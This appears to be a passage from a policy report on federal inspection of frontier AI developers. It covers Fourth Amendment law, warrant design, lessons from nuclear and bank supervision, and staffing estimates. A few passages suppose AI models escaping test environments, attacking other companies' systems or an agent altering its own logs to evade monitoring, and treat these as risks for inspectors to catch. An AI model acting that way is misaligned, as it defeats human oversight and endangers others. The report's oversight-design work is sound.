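Congress would be reasoning in a circle if it ordered warrantless inspections and then argued that AI developers expect little privacy because of them. The Supreme Court noted in *Patel* that Los Angeles had "wisely" not made this argument. The Tenth Circuit read the remark to mean that courts should ignore the inspection clause when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated. The Third Circuit has also doubted that ordering inspections is enough to make an industry closely regulated, particularly if the industry existed long before the law.

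However, a new law's other requirements can help show that an industry is closely regulated. New York's junkyard statute was less than ten years old, and its inspection clause only three, when police carried out the inspection that the Court later upheld. The statute also required junkyards to have a license, keep detailed records and display their registration numbers. But the Court saw car junkyards as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had inspected for at least 140 years. Frontier AI has no such parent industry, so the precedent is weaker support for inspecting AI companies without a warrant.

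The strength of an inspection power would depend partly on how strictly Congress regulated AI in other ways. Developers would have much more reason to expect close government oversight under a law with licenses, mandatory records and binding safety standards than under one that mostly asked them to follow their own frameworks. If legislators chose light regulation to satisfy industry and added surprise inspections to satisfy safety advocates, the light regulation might undermine the inspection power.

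### Would AI inspections meet the three conditions?

Even if frontier AI were closely regulated, a warrantless inspection would have to meet all three conditions. The first is the easiest to meet, because few judges would doubt that the government has a substantial interest in preventing a model from attacking a power grid. The Tenth Circuit also requires some factual support for the claim that regulating the particular industry would help, and Congress could cite the incidents that the companies themselves disclosed.

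The second condition is the hardest. The government would argue that inspectors can't risk being turned away and having to come back, because someone with the right permissions can delete access logs in minutes. But getting a warrant before the visit would address that risk. The Tenth Circuit wants evidence from practice that such warrants don't work, or that so many businesses refuse entry that the agency can't get enough of them. The Sixth Circuit rejected warrantless inspections of precious-metal dealers' records after an official testified that only one dealer in three years had refused to show them.

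An AI agency would have no such evidence when it opened, and with only a few companies to inspect, it could hardly argue that it needed too many warrants to manage. It could begin with warrants and record every refusal, delay and missing log. It would need an exemption only if companies obstructed the inspections, and those records might then support one.

Whether a law meets the third condition depends on how it is drafted. It has to make clear what companies can expect and limit inspectors' choices about time, place and scope. Los Angeles's law failed this condition because any officer could search any hotel at any time. Kansas did better with rules that call for a visit every 15 to 24 months to a kennel that passed its last three inspections, but every 3 to 12 months to one that recently failed. Visits are always on a weekday between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The owner doesn't know the date but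 knows roughly how often inspectors will come. An AI law could do the same, with hours that suit a data center. The First Circuit has accepted inspection rules without time limits where limits would make the inspections unworkable, as with trucks that run all night.

### How a warrant can keep the surprise

Suppose there are six frontier developers and the agency plans 24 routine visits a year. A computer randomly selects the company and date for each visit. Shortly before a visit, an agency lawyer shows a judge the statute, the plan, the computer's selection and a list of the places and records inspectors want to see. The judge checks that the visit follows the plan and issues the warrant under seal. The company learns of the warrant when the inspectors hand over a copy at the front desk.

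The agency would need about two warrants a month, a trivial amount of work for the federal courts. It might not need to show most of them. The Supreme Court has assumed since *Barlow's* that the great majority of businesses will consent when an inspector asks. Inspectors should still carry a warrant each time, because without one, a developer that refused entry would have several hours to alter its logs.

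A warrant would not necessarily let inspectors force a door. In a 1970 liquor case, agents had broken the lock on a storeroom, and the Supreme Court ruled against them because the statute only made it an offense to refuse entry. Under the mine safety law, the government goes to court for an injunction when an operator refuses entry. An AI law should specify what happens in the hours after a refusal, when evidence is most at risk. It could make refusing a warrant grounds for suspending a license, and make it a crime to delete records once inspectors have arrived.

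In an emergency, such as a model that had escaped and was attacking other companies' systems, officials might be able to enter without first getting a warrant. That exception would not cover an inspector who only suspected that a company's last quarterly filing was inaccurate.

### Protection against political misuse

The Supreme Court worried in *Patel* that officers could use inspections as a "pretext to harass" hotel owners. Even if police searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, the Court noted, the owner still could not safely refuse. Harassment of an AI developer might be subtler. Monthly visits would take up senior engineers' time, and news of a surprise inspection could frighten customers and investors even if the inspectors found nothing.

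Critics have good reason to worry that a president could misuse inspections. A handful of companies compete for federal contracts and lobby on AI policy, and their executives praise or criticize the president in public. If ARI is right that the government holds back models on unspecified criteria, it already has considerable informal power over these companies. An inspection power would outlast any one administration, so people who trust the current president with it would also have to trust the next one.

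A neutral plan makes selective inspection harder and easier to notice. With 24 visits spread at random over six companies, each would get four on average. The chance that a particular company gets 12 or more is:

Σ C(24, k) × (1/6)^k × (5/6)^(24−k), for k from 12 to 24 ≈ 0.00017

That is about 1 in 6,000. If the agency published each company's visit count every year, a company that received half the visits would have strong evidence that the draw was faulty.

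For-cause inspections are the obvious way to evade the plan, because an official who wanted to punish a company could cite an anonymous complaint or a small discrepancy in a filing. A judge would review the stated reason, but would hear only from the agency and might not know that the president had attacked the company a week earlier. A law could require career staff to approve each for-cause visit, give the company a quick hearing afterward, and have an inspector general compare how the agency treated similar complaints about different companies. It could also ban White House staff from requesting inspections or seeing the raw results.

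The scope of the warrant matters as much as the choice of company. An inspector checking compute records does not need to read what employees wrote about an election. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Amicus Brief* in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, argues that an administrative search is reasonable only if it is linked to the government interest behind it. If courts adopted that rule, AI companies would have a useful defense against searches for evidence unrelated to the inspection.

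None of this would entirely stop a determined administration, and an agency could still use a legitimate inspection to find material for a case brought in bad faith. But a warrant at least requires officials to write down their reasons before they see the results.

### Consent, subpoenas and remote access

Congress could make consent to inspections a condition of a license. Kansas treats an application for a kennel license as consent to inspections and can suspend the license of anyone who refuses one. The approach helped the government in the gun dealers' case, where the Supreme Court noted that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows inspectors will come.

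Requiring companies to consent to inspections when they apply for a license is not a reliable way around the Fourth Amendment, because the government generally can't make someone give up a constitutional right in exchange for a license. The Tenth Circuit revived a kennel owner's claim on this point along with his main claim. If a warrantless inspection is itself unreasonable, consent on an application form probably won't make it lawful. Colorado and Iowa have a safer rule for kennels, which requires inspectors to get either the owner's actual consent or an administrative warrant.

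Consent to inspections is easier to defend when it is a term of a government contract, since a developer can turn down the Pentagon's business and still sell its models to everyone else. But a company with something to hide could avoid inspections by giving up the contract, and a company that never wanted one would not be covered.

An administrative subpoena is a written demand for records that an agency can issue itself, without a judge and without probable cause. The company can ask a judge or another neutral official to cancel it before facing any penalty. The Supreme Court recommended this route in *Patel* and cited a 2002 count of about 335 such powers across the federal government. Subpoenas would suit invoices, chip inventories and old training logs, but they give the company notice and don't show inspectors how people work. To reduce the risk of tampering, the Court said, officers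 could guard a hotel's register until the hearing. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an immediate order to preserve a copy of the logs, which the agency could not read until the company had had a chance to object.

Standing remote access would let the agency monitor some of a company's data continuously. The closest precedent is *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), in which the First Circuit upheld a Maine rule for lobster boats. The rule requires about 1,200 fishermen with federal permits to carry GPS trackers that record a boat's position every minute, even when its owner is using it for pleasure. The court reasoned that an automatic tracker leaves inspectors no discretion to abuse and that these trackers collect only times and positions. The state also did not have to prove that it had chosen the least intrusive method. The Supreme Court declined to hear the fisherman's appeal on October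 5, 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026).

By analogy, Congress might be able to require a meter that reports a data center's power use, or a daily fingerprint of a company's logs. Either would collect one narrow kind of data from every developer. A live feed of researchers' code and messages would be much harder to defend because it would reveal nearly everything the company does.

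The lobster case is weaker support than it seems, however. The fisherman had conceded in the trial court that lobstering was closely regulated, and the First Circuit held him to it. AI companies would not concede that about their own industry. The Fifth Circuit had also ruled against a similar GPS requirement for charter boats. In its brief in *Thompson v. Wilson*, the Cato Institute warned that the First Circuit's reasoning would let any agency impose constant tracking on any closely regulated industry. That is a reasonable worry about AI too, since adding a data field to an existing feed is much easier than sending inspectors to a building.

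### Rented data centers and customers' data

A developer that rents computing power from a cloud provider keeps much of the evidence in the provider's building. A warrant for the developer's headquarters would not let inspectors into that building, so the agency would need a second warrant or the provider's consent. The provider can hand over its own business records, such as invoices and chip assignments, and the agency could subpoena them without going through the developer.

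The law is less clear about who can consent to a search of the developer's files on the provider's machines. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* notes that a broad version of the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, because using almost any online product means sharing data with its provider.

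The Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, it held that police conduct a search when they obtain even a short period of a person's phone location data from a technology company (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). The case was about individuals' movements, so it doesn't settle whether a corporation has the same protection for training logs on a rented server. A careful agency would get a warrant that covers the files as well as the building.

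Inspectors might also see what a developer's customers typed into its models. Those customers have their own privacy interests, and revealing their conversations to the government could become a form of surveillance. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) criticizes the White House's AI policy framework for not limiting the data that the government may order technology companies to produce. An inspection law could fill part of that gap by letting inspectors count and time requests to a model but requiring a separate warrant to read the text.

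### Lawyers' documents and employees who won't talk

Inspectors who copy a company's messages will collect some from its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company can't make a training log privileged by emailing it to its general counsel. But it might have lawyers direct its safety investigations and then claim privilege over the reports. Congress could limit this by requiring developers to keep test results and incident records as ordinary business records. When copied files include privileged documents, the agency could have a separate team remove them before the inspectors see the rest.

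Even when inspectors have a right to enter a building, employees can generally decline an informal interview. If the agency has subpoena power, it can order them to testify, but they can still refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. A corporation has no such privilege, so it can't withhold its records on that ground.

Many employees would stay silent simply because they want to keep their jobs. An engineer is unlikely to contradict the company's account while one of its lawyers takes notes. The law could let employees choose whether a company lawyer attends, require the company to provide a private room, and ban retaliation against anyone who talks to inspectors. Employees would also need to know that a confidentiality agreement can't stop them from answering.

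### What existing law allows

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews a long list of existing federal powers and concludes that the government could not track and license frontier AI without a new law. It finds that several of those powers could cover part of that work.

| Authority | What it allows | What it lacks for inspections |
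|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Demand information from companies, including by subpoena | A purpose beyond national defense; a tradition of inspecting anyone |
| Export controls | Require licenses to send some software, data and hardware abroad | A clear hold on models that a company trains and uses at home |
| Conditions on federal money | Make safety rules a term of contracts and perhaps grants | Reach over companies that decline the money |
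| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers | Act against unfair or deceptive practices; study an industry | Safety standards for training and internal use |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Possibly seize or shut down computers in a national emergency | Any use in routine oversight |

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the closest existing authority for such inspections, and the Biden administration's reporting order appears to have relied on it. But the Commerce Department has mostly used the section to survey industries that matter to national defense, and it last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Congress also renews the act for only a few years at a time, so it is a poor basis for a permanent inspectorate.

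The FTC could help in a narrower set of cases. If a developer falsely told the public that no employee could use a model before it passed certain tests, the commission might treat the statement as deceptive. It would find it harder to act against a developer that had promised nothing, even one with worse internal practices.

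## How do permanent inspectors work in nuclear plants and banks?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating U.S. nuclear power plant, and the Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks it supervises. These officials learn far more than occasional visitors could, but both systems have had serious failures. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a resident inspector saw signs of corrosion about two years before anyone realized how bad it was. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners recorded many weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them before it failed.

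### What a resident inspector does

The NRC's predecessor tested resident inspectors from 1974 to 1976, and the NRC had 20 in place in 1978. The program grew faster after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. By 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC. They live nearby, have an office at the plant and work there on some evenings and weekends. *A Day in the Life of an NRC Resident Inspector* describes how they start each morning in the control room, where operators tell them the state of the plant. They also attend the managers' daily planning meeting. An inspector who hears there that a crew will repair a cooling pump at two o'clock can go and watch. At other times, inspectors read the operators' logbooks,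 walk through the plant or observe tests of important equipment.

Specialists from the NRC's regional offices conduct another 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, covering subjects such as fire protection, security and radiation, according to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*. An AI agency could divide the work similarly. A resident inspector would know who does what at the company, and experts in cybersecurity or biological weapons would visit for a week at a time.

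The inspectors' right of access comes from a regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. Once inspectors have identified themselves and complied with the plant's security and safety controls, the company must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The company must also ensure that its employees and contractors don't tell others an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10*. Another part of the regulation, in a copy from the NRC, requires an on-site office with "both visual and acoustic privacy", so an employee can talk to an inspector there without a manager watching or overhearing.

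Congress could copy the ban on announcing inspectors almost word for word. The standard of access would be harder to copy, because employees of an AI developer have very different permissions. Many can use an unreleased model, but far fewer can copy its weights. A law that promised inspectors the same access as "regular employees" would lead to disputes over which employees it meant. The law would be clearer if it listed the logs, internal models and meetings that inspectors may access.

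The nuclear rule also has a legal advantage because nobody can run a commercial reactor without a license. When a commenter objected that the rule allowed the kind of warrantless search the Supreme Court had rejected in *Barlow's*, the NRC replied that license holders had consented in advance to lawful inspections. An AI agency could not make the same argument unless Congress created a license for developers, and even then courts might not accept it.

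Resident inspectors could grow too close to the people they inspect. The NRC forbids them to socialize with plant employees and moves them to other sites after some years. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are only a few companies to rotate between, and each new inspector would arrive knowing a competitor's secrets.

It is difficult to measure how much resident inspectors have improved safety because every site has had them for more than 40 years, leaving no similar plants without them for comparison. The NRC credits them with faster responses to events at plants, which is plausible but is the agency's own judgment.

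### Grading findings by risk

The NRC gives many inspection findings a color, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red for high significance. Where it can, it bases the color on how much the problem increased the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. More serious findings lead to more inspections.

Engineers can make these estimates because they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail. If an inspector at an AI developer found that the system monitoring the company's internal agents had been off for a week, nobody could calculate how much that increased the chance of a catastrophe. The agency could still rate findings by color, but it would have to choose the color by judging what the agents could do, which systems they could reach and whether anyone would have noticed a problem.

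In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules, following an executive order that told it to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power (Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). The NRC also expects many more applications for new reactors, and GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published the same month, recommends that the agency improve how it assesses its workforce needs. If the same experts license new reactors and inspect old ones, a rush of applications could leave them less time for inspections. An AI office that both approved releases and inspected companies could face the same problem whenever several developers finished models at once.

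### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, were repairing a cracked tube that passed through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. They found a cavity in the lid next to the tube, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Only a thin steel lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water at that spot.

The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reactor. If the water leaks through a crack and evaporates, it leaves behind the acid, which can corrode the lid under the right conditions, as the NRC explains. The agency had known about this danger for years. In 1993 the industry concluded that severe corrosion was unlikely because someone would detect the leak first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

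Plant inspections did not detect the leak in time. An NRC resident inspector saw rust and boric acid on the lid during a refueling shutdown in 2000 (pictured in GAO, 2004), but the NRC did not discover the cavity.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had not followed up adequately on earlier problems at reactors. The owner had not ensured that safety issues got enough attention, and the NRC had not put together the information it already had. Only two similar cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987, which may help explain why the discovery surprised almost everyone.

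Senior NRC managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency also ordered other operators to inspect their reactor lids. It was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed the organizational problems behind the incident.

AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of 1993. A company might accept that a model could try to escape a test environment but argue that its monitoring would catch the attempt. An inspector who shared that belief might take a blocked attempt as proof that the monitoring works. It would be safer to treat the blocked attempt as a reason to look for others that the monitoring missed.

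Inspectors also need to hear about problems at other companies. If an AI agent at one developer finds a way to alter its own logs, inspectors at every other developer should check for the same weakness within days. An AI agency would need a power like the NRC's to order such checks across the industry.

### How bank examiners work

Federal regulators normally conduct a full on-site examination of a bank every 12 months, though they can wait 18 months for smaller banks that meet certain conditions. To comply with a new law, regulators raised the asset limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

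A large bank has a dedicated team of examiners that follows it all year. They study its loans, investments, cash and management, and rate it under CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each part gets a score from 1, the best, to 5.

When Fed examiners find a problem at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank does not fix it, they can move to an informal agreement and then to a formal order, which can lead to fines. Examination findings are confidential.

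Banks cooperate partly because they always need the government. A bank can't operate without a charter, few customers would trust one without deposit insurance, and regulators can refuse to let a badly rated bank buy another. AI developers don't currently depend on the government in this way, and the MONITOR Act's release approvals would make them only partly dependent.

### Why the Fed was too slow at Silicon Valley Bank

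Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits from technology start-ups and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and said it needed more capital. Customers withdrew $40 billion the next day and were expected to ask for another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank, according to a Senate Banking Committee document.

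The Fed knew a great deal about Silicon Valley Bank's problems. It had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, according to its own review (Federal Reserve). Other banks had around 10 open findings (Blockworks, *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*).

In November 2021, examiners were considering a lower rating for SVB's governance. Fed Board staff let them skip that year's rating so they could gather enough support for a downgrade, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. A new examination in early 2022 found basic weaknesses in the bank's board, risk management and internal audit. The Fed sent SVB three urgent findings about these weaknesses on May 31.

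*The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, recounts that examiners then spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement with the bank and had not delivered it when the bank failed. In November 2022, they also planned to downgrade SVB's rating for interest rate risk, but did not finish before the failure. The bank failed about 16 months after examiners first considered the governance downgrade.

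Even the ratings the Fed did issue were too favorable. SVB still had a 2 for liquidity in August 2022, although problems examiners found in late 2021 would have justified a much worse score, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes*.

Rapid growth made Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) harder to supervise. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, first finds that supervisors did not adapt their approach for regional banks as SVB's risks changed. SVB later moved to the program for large banks, but supervisors did not examine its interest rate risk more closely for some time. A small AI developer could grow even faster. An agency that waited for it to cross a revenue threshold and then took a year to form a team might start work after the company had trained its most dangerous model.

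Many of the findings were also about the wrong things. Supervisors criticized how SVB measured interest rate risk but never required it to change the bonds that created the risk, according to EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026). A witness similarly argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors were assertive, "just not about the risks that were SVB's undoing".

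### The dispute over the cause

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed, under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. Barr also blamed a policy change that had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive.

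His successor, Michelle Bowman, disagreed about the policy change. She commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm, and announced its first findings in September 2026. The review found that Fed staff knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, but that examiners believed it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. It also found that looser rules for regional banks had not caused the delays, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026).

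The Fed did not release the full report, so outsiders can't check how Starling reached this conclusion. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, notes that the first findings assessed three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history to justify more deregulation. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, also argues that the Board's own decisions made the failure possible.

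In its second set of findings, which Bowman described in testimony published on November 30, Starling reported that staff did take substantial action, but that this didn't solve the problem because the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks shared responsibility and authority. Even the four people who had led supervision disagreed about their powers. Three described the job as an executive one, while the fourth thought authority was more widely shared (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026)).

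The Barr and Starling reviews disagree about deregulation, but both describe supervisors who found problems and did not get them fixed. An AI agency could have the same problem if its inspectors had to persuade several offices before acting. A law could require one named official to respond to every urgent finding within a few days and to explain in writing any decision to wait.

### Changes at the Fed since 2025

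In October 2025, the Fed published principles that tell supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and have banks fix them early. Bowman has since cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. The Fed is also reorganizing bank supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Examination teams must now report monthly to supervision leaders on any matter where they were unsure whether to act.

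An AI agency could easily copy the monthly report, which might be especially useful there because inspectors would often be unsure. Bowman's emphasis on material risks is harder to apply. She argues in *Modernizing financial regulation* that "more findings do not equal better supervision", and SVB's 31 open findings support her. But bank examiners largely agree on what the material risks are, whereas at an AI developer, a lapse in procedure, such as staff approving agents' actions without reading them, might be the only early sign of danger. The agency should act on fewer, more important findings, but it can't dismiss a finding just because it concerns procedure.

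### How well do these models fit AI?

| Feature | Nuclear plants | Banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Detailed and tied to a licensed design | Mature rules for capital and liquidity, plus judgment | Mostly frameworks that developers write themselves |
| Equipment or business | Changes slowly over decades | Familiar products, but the balance sheet changes daily | New models and training methods within months |
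| Number of sites | Dozens, each with a clear boundary | Thousands of banks, most of them small | A few companies, with rented data centers and remote staff |
| Speed of failure | Years for corrosion, minutes for some accidents | Over a year of warnings at SVB, then a two-day run | Possibly hours, if a model acts on its own |
| Signs before harm | Leaks, rust and instrument readings | Losses and withdrawals that examiners can count | Test results and logs that may be incomplete or misleading |

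Permanent inspectors are more practical in AI than in nuclear power or banking because there are fewer companies to inspect. The biggest obstacle is the lack of settled standards. A reactor inspector can compare a valve with the approved design and record any difference as a finding. An AI developer has no such design for its model's abilities. It makes predictions, trains the model and then tests it, and it may still be discovering new abilities months later.

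A developer could honestly tell an inspector in March that its model can't break into a well-defended network, but be wrong by June because an employee has found a better way to use the model. The inspector would need to ask how the company learned of the change, how quickly it told the people in charge of safety, and whether it limited the model's use in the meantime.

Banks are a closer match, because examiners already judge managers and a business that keeps changing. But they can calculate some of the most important risks. For a small change in interest rates, the loss on a bond portfolio is roughly:

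loss ≈ D × Δr × V

V is the bond portfolio's value, D is its duration, a measure in years of how sensitive the bonds are to interest rates, and Δr is the rise in rates. A hypothetical bank with $100 billion in bonds and a duration of five years would lose about 5 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $5 billion, if rates rose by one percentage point. An examiner can compare that loss with the bank's capital in an afternoon. No similar formula exists for the harm a new AI model might do, so an AI inspector would have less to show a skeptical superior or a judge.

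The Fed's pace would also be far too slow for AI. In the seven months that examiners spent drafting the agreement with SVB, a developer could train a model, use it internally and replace it with a better one. An AI agency would need to be able to impose temporary measures within hours, such as limiting which employees and systems can use a model while officials investigate. The agency might restrict a safe model by mistake, but it could lift a temporary limit much more easily than it could undo a model's escape.

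A resident inspector at an AI developer might start the day by checking which large computing jobs had run overnight, which unreleased models staff were using and which AI agent actions the monitoring system had blocked. The most useful part of the day could be the meeting where managers decide whether to give a new model to more employees. An inspector in such meetings at OpenAI might have heard the safety warnings that executives reportedly dismissed. But the inspector would still have had to recognize that the warnings were serious, and someone at the agency would have had to act on them.

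## Who would do the inspecting, and how many people would it take?

About 100 people could inspect six frontier developers for roughly $45 million a year. That is small for a federal agency, but about a third of the staff would need experience that few people outside the developers have. The government has no such team today. Congress would have to decide whether the inspectors should be federal employees or private auditors, and who should pay them.

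### The skills a team needs

| Skill | What the inspector would do | Supply in government |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | Judge whether the compute and utilization a company reports are plausible | Very scarce; Energy Department supercomputing staff come closest |
| Model evaluation | Repeat the company's tests and design new ones | Scarce; a small group at CAISI |
| Information security | Find out who could copy a model or turn off its monitoring | Good people at several agencies, all in demand |
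| Digital forensics | Preserve logs and spot altered entries | Available at the FBI and inspectors general |
| Investigation | Interview staff and compare their accounts | Plentiful |
| Law | Get warrants and handle privileged documents | Plentiful |

An experienced fraud investigator could probably learn to read a cluster's job records in a few months. Learning to tell whether 30% utilization on a 100,000-chip run is normal or a sign that the company is hiding something takes much longer, and almost the only place to learn it is a company that does such runs. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's policy blueprint, argues that any credible government evaluator will have to hire people from frontier labs for this reason.

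### What the government has now

CAISI, now officially CAISSI, is the obvious first candidate to do the inspecting, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* does not list inspection among the center's tasks. One of the listed tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would be an awkward home for an inspectorate because its main job is economic growth. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when Congress split the agency largely because of that conflict. Some lawmakers have similar doubts about keeping CAISI in Commerce and have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI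 the AI agency we need*.

CAISI is small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a separate $10 million loan spread over two years brought its funding to about $15 million in fiscal 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times that, according to Transformer. An AP story published by ABC News in November put the $10 million alone at one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that the UK spends $80 million to $90 million.

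Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people. Its budget suggests a similar number. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical post at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overhead, so $10 million would pay for about 29 posts.

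Even a few dozen people are hard to keep. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The center's Frontier Assessment team was not hiring, according to the center's careers page, which NIST (2026) last updated on September 30.

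A new inspectorate therefore could not simply borrow CAISI's staff. The center would need more people even for its present work. In May, IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it in this area, or $26 million for a minimal version. Neither figure includes the cost of inspecting companies.

### An estimate of the staff

The following estimate is an illustration. It assumes six developers, each with six resident inspectors. That is more than the two or so at a nuclear plant, but a developer's residents would have to cover several specialties and more than one site. The agency would also make four visits a year to each developer, with eight inspectors spending 15 working days on each visit, including preparation and writing up. The number of posts is:

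posts = c × r + (c × v × n × d) / w + s

Here c is the number of developers, r is the residents at each, v is the visits to each per year, n is the inspectors on a visit, d is the days each of them spends on it, w is the days a person works in a year and s is the support staff. With 210 working days a year and 50 people for laboratory, legal and security work:

6 × 6 + (6 × 4 × 8 × 15) / 210 + 50 ≈ 36 + 14 + 50 = 100

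By IFP's method for CAISI, each post would cost about $454,000. That is $350,000 plus 10% for other overhead, with another 10% of that subtotal for contractors and 8% for compute.

| Scenario | Residents | Visit posts | Support | Total | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 36 | 14 | 50 | 100 | $45 million |
| No residents | 0 | 14 | 50 | 64 | $29 million |
| Two residents per developer | 12 | 14 | 50 | 76 | $35 million |
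| Monthly visits | 36 | 41 | 50 | 127 | $58 million |
| Twelve developers | 72 | 27 | 50 | 149 | $68 million |
| Twelve developers, ten residents each, six visits by ten people for 25 days, 100 support staff | 120 | 86 | 100 | 306 | $139 million |

Visits require fewer staff than resident inspectors. The agency could double the number of visits by adding 14 posts. If it instead dropped the residents and visited every developer monthly, it would save only nine posts compared with the base case, and no one from the agency would be at a given developer on most days.

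The number of support posts, 50, is the least certain part of the estimate. An agency that only read logs would need fewer, and one that ran its own tests on every internal model could need several times as many. Some of these staff might duplicate the work of CAISI's testers. An inspectorate and a fully funded CAISI would together cost about $130 million a year if they shared no staff.

That is more than Congress seems ready to spend. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, treats that figure as the minimum. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would appropriate no money for its new office. Another House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, according to Transformer. The administration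 asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. The UK spends a much larger share of its government budget on this work. IFP calculates that the same share in the United States would be $850 million.

Only some of the staff in the base case have to be frontier AI experts. Suppose two of the six residents at each developer, three of the eight inspectors on each visit and 15 of the support staff need to have worked on large training runs or evaluations. That comes to 12 + 5 + 15, or 32 people.

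If these experts serve for two years and spend the first six months getting security clearances and learning the job, each is fully productive for only 18 months. The agency would then need about 43 on its payroll to have 32 fully productive at any time, and would have to recruit more than 20 a year.

### Can the government pay enough?

The top salary on the government's general pay scale was $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to IFP. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. An engineer who moved from OpenAI to the government might give up close to 90% of their income.

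Some people will accept that. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety, and Transformer writes that the center is widely thought to have some of Washington's strongest technical talent. But persuading a few unusually committed researchers is easier than recruiting 20 a year. What happened to Burns won't help, because candidates now have to consider that the White House may object to where they used to work.

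The government has several ways to hire faster or pay more:

- **Senior scientific posts.** NIST can pay some senior researchers above the general scale, though still far below what frontier developers pay.
- **Special hiring authority.** OpenAI's blueprint recommends powers like those the Commerce Department used to staff its semiconductor program. Khan points out that these make hiring faster but don't close the pay gap.
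- **Independent pay scales.** Since 1989, federal bank regulators have been able to set their own pay outside the general scale, so that they can compete for staff with each other and with banks.
- **Temporary technologists.** The Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, into agencies for two years.
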